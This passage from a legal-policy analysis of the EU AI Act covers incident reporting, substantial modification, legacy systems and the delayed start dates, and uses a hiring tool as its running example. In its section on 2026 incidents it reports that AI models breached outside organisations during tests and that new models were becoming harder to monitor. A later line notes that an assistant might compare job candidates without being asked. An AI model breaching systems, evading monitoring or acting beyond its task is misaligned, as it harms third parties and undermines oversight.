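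DIGITALEUROPE objected to one body, the AI Office, having the power to draft rules and guidance, interpret them and punish those who break them. It wanted the office to become an independent body. The legislators kept it inside the Commission, but they gave companies rights of defence and access to the file, and gave the EU's Court of Justice full power to review the fines.

### The incidents of 2026

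Article 73 does not yet bind the makers of hiring tools, but Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They must report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no fixed number of days. The Commission has issued a template for these reports too, and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

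In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had breached outside organisations during tests. OpenAI notified the AI Office of its incident, which affected the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. But in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, made public by independent researchers, that involved the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' most serious allegations. The Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

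The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October it had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

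In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

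*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One concern is the Act's exemption for research. Legal experts have questioned whether the rules cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

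DIGITALEUROPE had strongly supported a research exemption in 2023, as had Parliament and the Council, on the ground that systems in development typically have no operational impact on individuals. That described most AI research reasonably well at the time, but the 2026 incidents show that it is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable models. The Act is stricter about high-risk systems in one respect, since a provider that tries out an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants under the Act's rules for real-world testing must report serious incidents.

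The reporting threshold is also weak because Article 3's definition of a serious incident does not include unauthorised access to computers. A developer can therefore argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in caused one of the listed harms. Euractiv inferred from OpenAI's choices that the company might be reading the duty narrowly.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation even when a developer reports an incident. It adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by developers, affected companies and government evaluators.

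## Substantial modification, older systems and the delay

When the software company corrects the fault that kept mothers off the shortlists, it changes a product it has already assessed. Most corrections have no further legal consequences, but Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for any that amounts to a substantial modification, even if only the supermarket chain will use the altered tool.

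### How the definition changed between 2021 and 2024

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Change after sale that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Same | Same | Same |
| Planned changes | Exempt only in systems that keep learning | Same | Exempt in all systems, if foreseen in the risk assessment | Exempt in all systems, if foreseen in the first conformity assessment |
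| Several changes taken together | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The Commission's wording was broad, because accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems and almost every useful update to a ranking tool changes its accuracy. The proposal made one exception. If a system continued to learn after sale, a change to it did not count as substantial if the provider had determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Parliament extended the idea to all high-risk systems by leaving planned changes out of the definition of substantial modification, and the negotiators largely accepted this. The law also keeps the separate exception for systems that continue to learn.

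The final definition omits Parliament's reference to a series of modifications. A company could release twenty updates in a year that are each too small to affect compliance but together change the rankings substantially. The definition still uses the first conformity assessment as its baseline, so a careful company would compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, not the previous version.

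If the chain makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider of the modified tool under Article 25 and must carry out the new assessment, write a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. The software company is no longer the provider of that version, but it must cooperate and give the chain the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 law, as published on EUR-Lex, added breaches of this duty to cooperate to the list in Article 99(4), so they can now lead to fines under that provision.

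### A patch, a retraining and a new use

Suppose the software company closes a security hole without changing how the tool ranks people. Cybersecurity is one of the Act's requirements, so on a very literal reading even this patch "affects" compliance. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, points to a more sensible test. The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in almost the same way, and under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, the test is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. An ordinary patch does not, but a patch might if it stopped the tool from reading an old file format, so that it rejected some applicants' CVs unread.

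Whether planned retraining counts as a substantial modification depends on how precise the plan is. A company might state in the original documentation that it will retrain the tool every quarter on the past year's applications, and release the new version only if each age group's share of the shortlists stays within two percentage points of the tested figure. A retraining that passes this check is not a substantial modification. The company can no longer rely on the plan if it releases a version in which the share for applicants over fifty has fallen by five points.

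Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A company could try to claim that it foresaw everything by stating that it may retrain the tool on any data at any time. No outside body checks a hiring tool's documentation before sale, so an authority might discover this only years later. The authority should reject such a plan, because the documentation has to describe the planned changes and explain how the system will continue to comply.

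Using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss is the easiest of the three changes to classify. Annex III lists recruitment separately from decisions on promotion and dismissal, and Schnurr argues that a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification. His example is a retailer that starts using its hiring tool to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.

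The definition may still leave a gap, because it requires a change to the AI system. A chain that uploaded its staff files to an unaltered tool could argue that it had changed nothing, and so might avoid becoming the provider. It would still breach its duties as a deployer by ignoring the instructions for use. The Commission could close the gap by stating that a new use is itself a change to the system.

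Other common changes are harder to classify. The chain's personnel department might use the supplier's settings page to give more weight to experience and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without altering the code or the training data. Or the supplier might replace the tool's general-purpose model with a newer, much more accurate one. Schnurr does not think the law settles either case. The settings change seems easier to classify, since a supplier that offers adjustable weights can test the whole permitted range before sale.

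The definition also works badly when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and the estimates improve. The alarm system may now perform worse, because its supplier tested it with the old estimates. Neither supplier has made a substantial modification, so no new assessment is due. Monitoring under Article 72, which covers interaction with other AI systems, may be the only way to discover the problem.

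### Requests for a clearer line

In 2021, DIGITALEUROPE complained about recurring costs, including those of repeat assessments. It compared the likely costs with those of the GDPR but expected them to continue for longer. In a footnote, it wrote that the term "substantial modification" needed further clarification, but it did not suggest a definition.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. The makers of hiring tools also assess their own products, so they would not have to pay a certifier or wait for an appointment each time. The argument is stronger for medical devices, where outside bodies are involved and are short of staff.

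In October 2023, during the trilogues, DIGITALEUROPE asked the negotiators to distinguish substantial modifications more clearly from continuous maintenance and updates. The request was part of its objection to a notification procedure proposed by Parliament. Providers that considered their Annex III systems not to be high-risk would have to notify the authorities, which would have three months to object. DIGITALEUROPE feared that a software update could subject a product already on sale to this procedure and delay it by up to a year.

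The negotiators dropped the notification procedure. Providers must instead document their reasoning, as DIGITALEUROPE had proposed, and register the system. The negotiators also excluded planned changes from the definition of substantial modification, which helps with routine updates. Parliament's position of June 2023 already contained this wording, four months before DIGITALEUROPE's paper, so the paper cannot have been its source. The law still contains no list of updates that count as maintenance.

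DIGITALEUROPE also praised Parliament's rule that a company which turns a lower-risk system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and suggested a recital illustrating how the original supplier might help. The legislators went further and made cooperation a binding duty, and the 2026 law has now added fines for breaching it. Suppliers that wanted to settle cooperation by contract got less freedom than they had hoped for.

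OpenAI had an interest in the same rule. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME reported on in June 2023, it argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Article 25 of the 2024 law takes a similar approach, but the Commission's original proposal had already linked high risk to purpose, so the similarity is poor evidence that OpenAI influenced the law. The law also set separate duties for general-purpose models.

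The rule is difficult to apply when nobody clearly decides to put a system to a high-risk use. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general AI assistant, which some HR staff use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. At some point the company has put the assistant to a high-risk use, but the law does not define that point. If the threshold is low, thousands of ordinary employers could become providers without noticing. An assistant that plans its own work could also start comparing candidates without being asked.

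The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidance, which includes these guidelines. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. By contrast, the 2026 law set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product laws.

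Schnurr recommends that the guidelines contain general criteria, a classification of technical changes, and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. The EU's guidance on medical devices already works this way and includes a flowchart. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would benefit from predictable rules, as would their smaller competitors, which have fewer lawyers to interpret vague ones. Examples would help most with retraining and model replacement, because these happen often and the supplier usually knows about them in advance.

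### Systems sold before the rules apply

Under the legacy clause, Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the high-risk rules start only if its design changes significantly after that date. The only exception is the bans in Article 5, which apply regardless. A company with a hiring tool already on the market therefore has no duty under the Act to monitor the tool or report incidents until it makes such a change.

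According to Recital 39 of the 2026 law, if a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design remains unchanged. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls the first unit the decisive factor. The software company could therefore sell its tool to one bakery in November 2027 and then, unchanged, to a thousand supermarkets in 2028 and 2029 without bringing it under the Act.

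This is generous by the standards of EU product law, which normally applies based on when each individual product reaches the market. DIGITALEUROPE therefore had good reason to want the one-unit rule in the articles, but the final Article 111(2) refers only to systems placed on the market before the date, and the rule about units appears only in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article. A rejected applicant could argue that a copy sold in 2029 is a new system, though the recital makes that argument hard to win.

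The Act uses different words for the change that ends this protection and for a substantial modification, but a recital of the 2024 law describes the two as equivalent in substance. They do not fit together perfectly:

| Question | Substantial modification | Legacy clause |
|---|---|---|
| What must change? | Compliance or the intended purpose | The design, and significantly |
| Do planned changes count? | No, if the first conformity assessment foresaw them | Not stated |
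| Result | New conformity assessment | The whole Act applies, including the first conformity assessment |

An older tool has probably never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so its maker has no approved plan to rely on. Quarterly retraining that is harmless for a new tool could therefore end an old tool's protection. However, Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design. The Commission's 2021 proposal also mentioned changes in intended purpose, and the recital of the 2024 law still does. If a chain began using an old hiring tool for dismissals without altering it, the tool would keep its protection under the article's wording but lose it under the recital's.

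The clause makes sense for lifts, which stay in place for decades and which nobody wants to tear out because of a new law. For software, it gives companies an incentive to leave faults unfixed. A supplier that discovers its old hiring tool is unfair to older applicants may have to redesign it, and a thorough redesign would bring the tool under the Act, while leaving the fault alone would not. Equality law still applies to the employer, but no one has to look for the problem. Customers may solve part of this by refusing to buy tools that do not comply.

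Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Older systems in the private sector have no such deadline, so the Act will eventually cover a city council's hiring tool but may never cover an identical one in a supermarket.

### From 48 months to fixed dates

The legacy clause makes the starting date especially important, because each month of delay lets more products in under it.

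| Source | Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | 24 months after entry into force | 24 months after entry into force |
| Council, 2022 | 36 months | 36 months |
| DIGITALEUROPE, 2023 | At least 48 months | At least 48 months |
| 2024 law | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| DIGITALEUROPE, 2025 | 12 months after standards are ready | 12 months after standards are ready |
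| Commission, 2025 | 6 months after it confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after it confirms this, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| 2026 law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In 2023, DIGITALEUROPE wanted 48 months so that companies would have time to build harmonised standards into their products, and authorities and certifiers would have time to prepare. It cited the EU's medical device rules, whose transition period the Commission had proposed to extend by at least three and a half years because of problems with product assessments.

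The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so makers of Annex I products got almost exactly 48 months to comply, and makers of hiring tools got 40. DIGITALEUROPE's forecast was better than that of the legislators, who rejected the figure it requested. They postponed the dates only after the standards bodies had missed their deadlines and many governments had failed to name authorities. These failures would have created strong pressure for a delay even without lobbying.

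The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They were due in February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May (Duball 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Before then, a company preparing for August could not be sure how the Commission would classify its product, and afterwards it had only the draft to work from.

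In 2025 the Commission wanted to tie the rules' start date to the availability of standards and guidance. Small-business groups liked this because companies would not have to follow the rules before that help was available. But a maker of hiring tools might have had only six months' notice of the date. Parliament and the Council both chose fixed dates instead. The deal kept the Commission's two latest possible dates and ruled out an earlier start.

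Fixed dates make planning easier, but they rule out the earlier start that the Commission's condition would have allowed. If standards and guidance had been ready by the end of 2026, the rules for hiring tools could have started in mid-2027. Now job applicants must wait until December 2027, even if the standards are ready earlier. If the standards are late again, companies will ask for another delay, citing the first as a precedent. A recital of the 2026 law tells the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but nothing happens automatically if it fails to do so.

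In November 2026, months after BEUC and other critics had failed to stop the delay, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk. The best argument against the delay is that public institutions and standards bodies caused most of the missed deadlines, but job seekers will go another 16 months without the Act's protection against bad hiring tools, and longer if employers keep using older ones.

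The supporters' reasons also apply less to the duties after sale than to those before it. A company needs a technical standard to know how accurate its tool must be, but it doesn't need one to count how often managers overrule the rankings. The law already sets the deadlines for reporting incidents. The legislators could have let reporting begin earlier and used the results to improve the standards, although companies would first have needed to know whether their systems were high-risk.

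### Articles 72 and 73 before the high-risk rules

Under the Act's text, the duty to report may already apply. The delay in Article 113 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the main duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73, on post-market monitoring and incident reporting, are in Chapter IX, so they fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. So does Article 43 on conformity assessment, which is in Section 5 of Chapter III.

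The wording of the 2024 law somewhat supports the view that this has consequences. When its drafters postponed the rules for Annex I products by an extra year, they expressly included "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". The 2026 law replaced that sentence with one that lacks the phrase. A lawyer could therefore argue that the legislators deliberately chose not to postpone the corresponding obligations in 2026.

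The maker of a hiring tool is still very unlikely to have to monitor it today. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, and Article 6 determines which systems those are. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft treats Article 6 as postponed, to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. On that reading, no system is legally high-risk until those dates, so there is none to monitor. Article 72 also requires providers to check that their systems continue to comply with requirements that do not yet apply.

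The legacy clause also leads to this result. A tool sold in early 2027 will be on the market before the high-risk rules start, so the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after the date they start. It would be odd if its provider had to report incidents in 2027 but could stop once the high-risk rules began. The clause refers to the date when "Chapter III" applies. The chapter's sections start at different times, but recital 39 makes clear that the relevant date is when the provisions that concern the system apply.

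The most likely exception is the duty under Article 60 to report serious incidents during tests on real applicants. The delay does not mention Article 60 either. Since that article also refers to high-risk systems, a provider could object that none exist yet. But the provider would be relying on the Act's permission to test on real people while denying the reporting duty attached to it, so an authority would have good reason to insist on the report.
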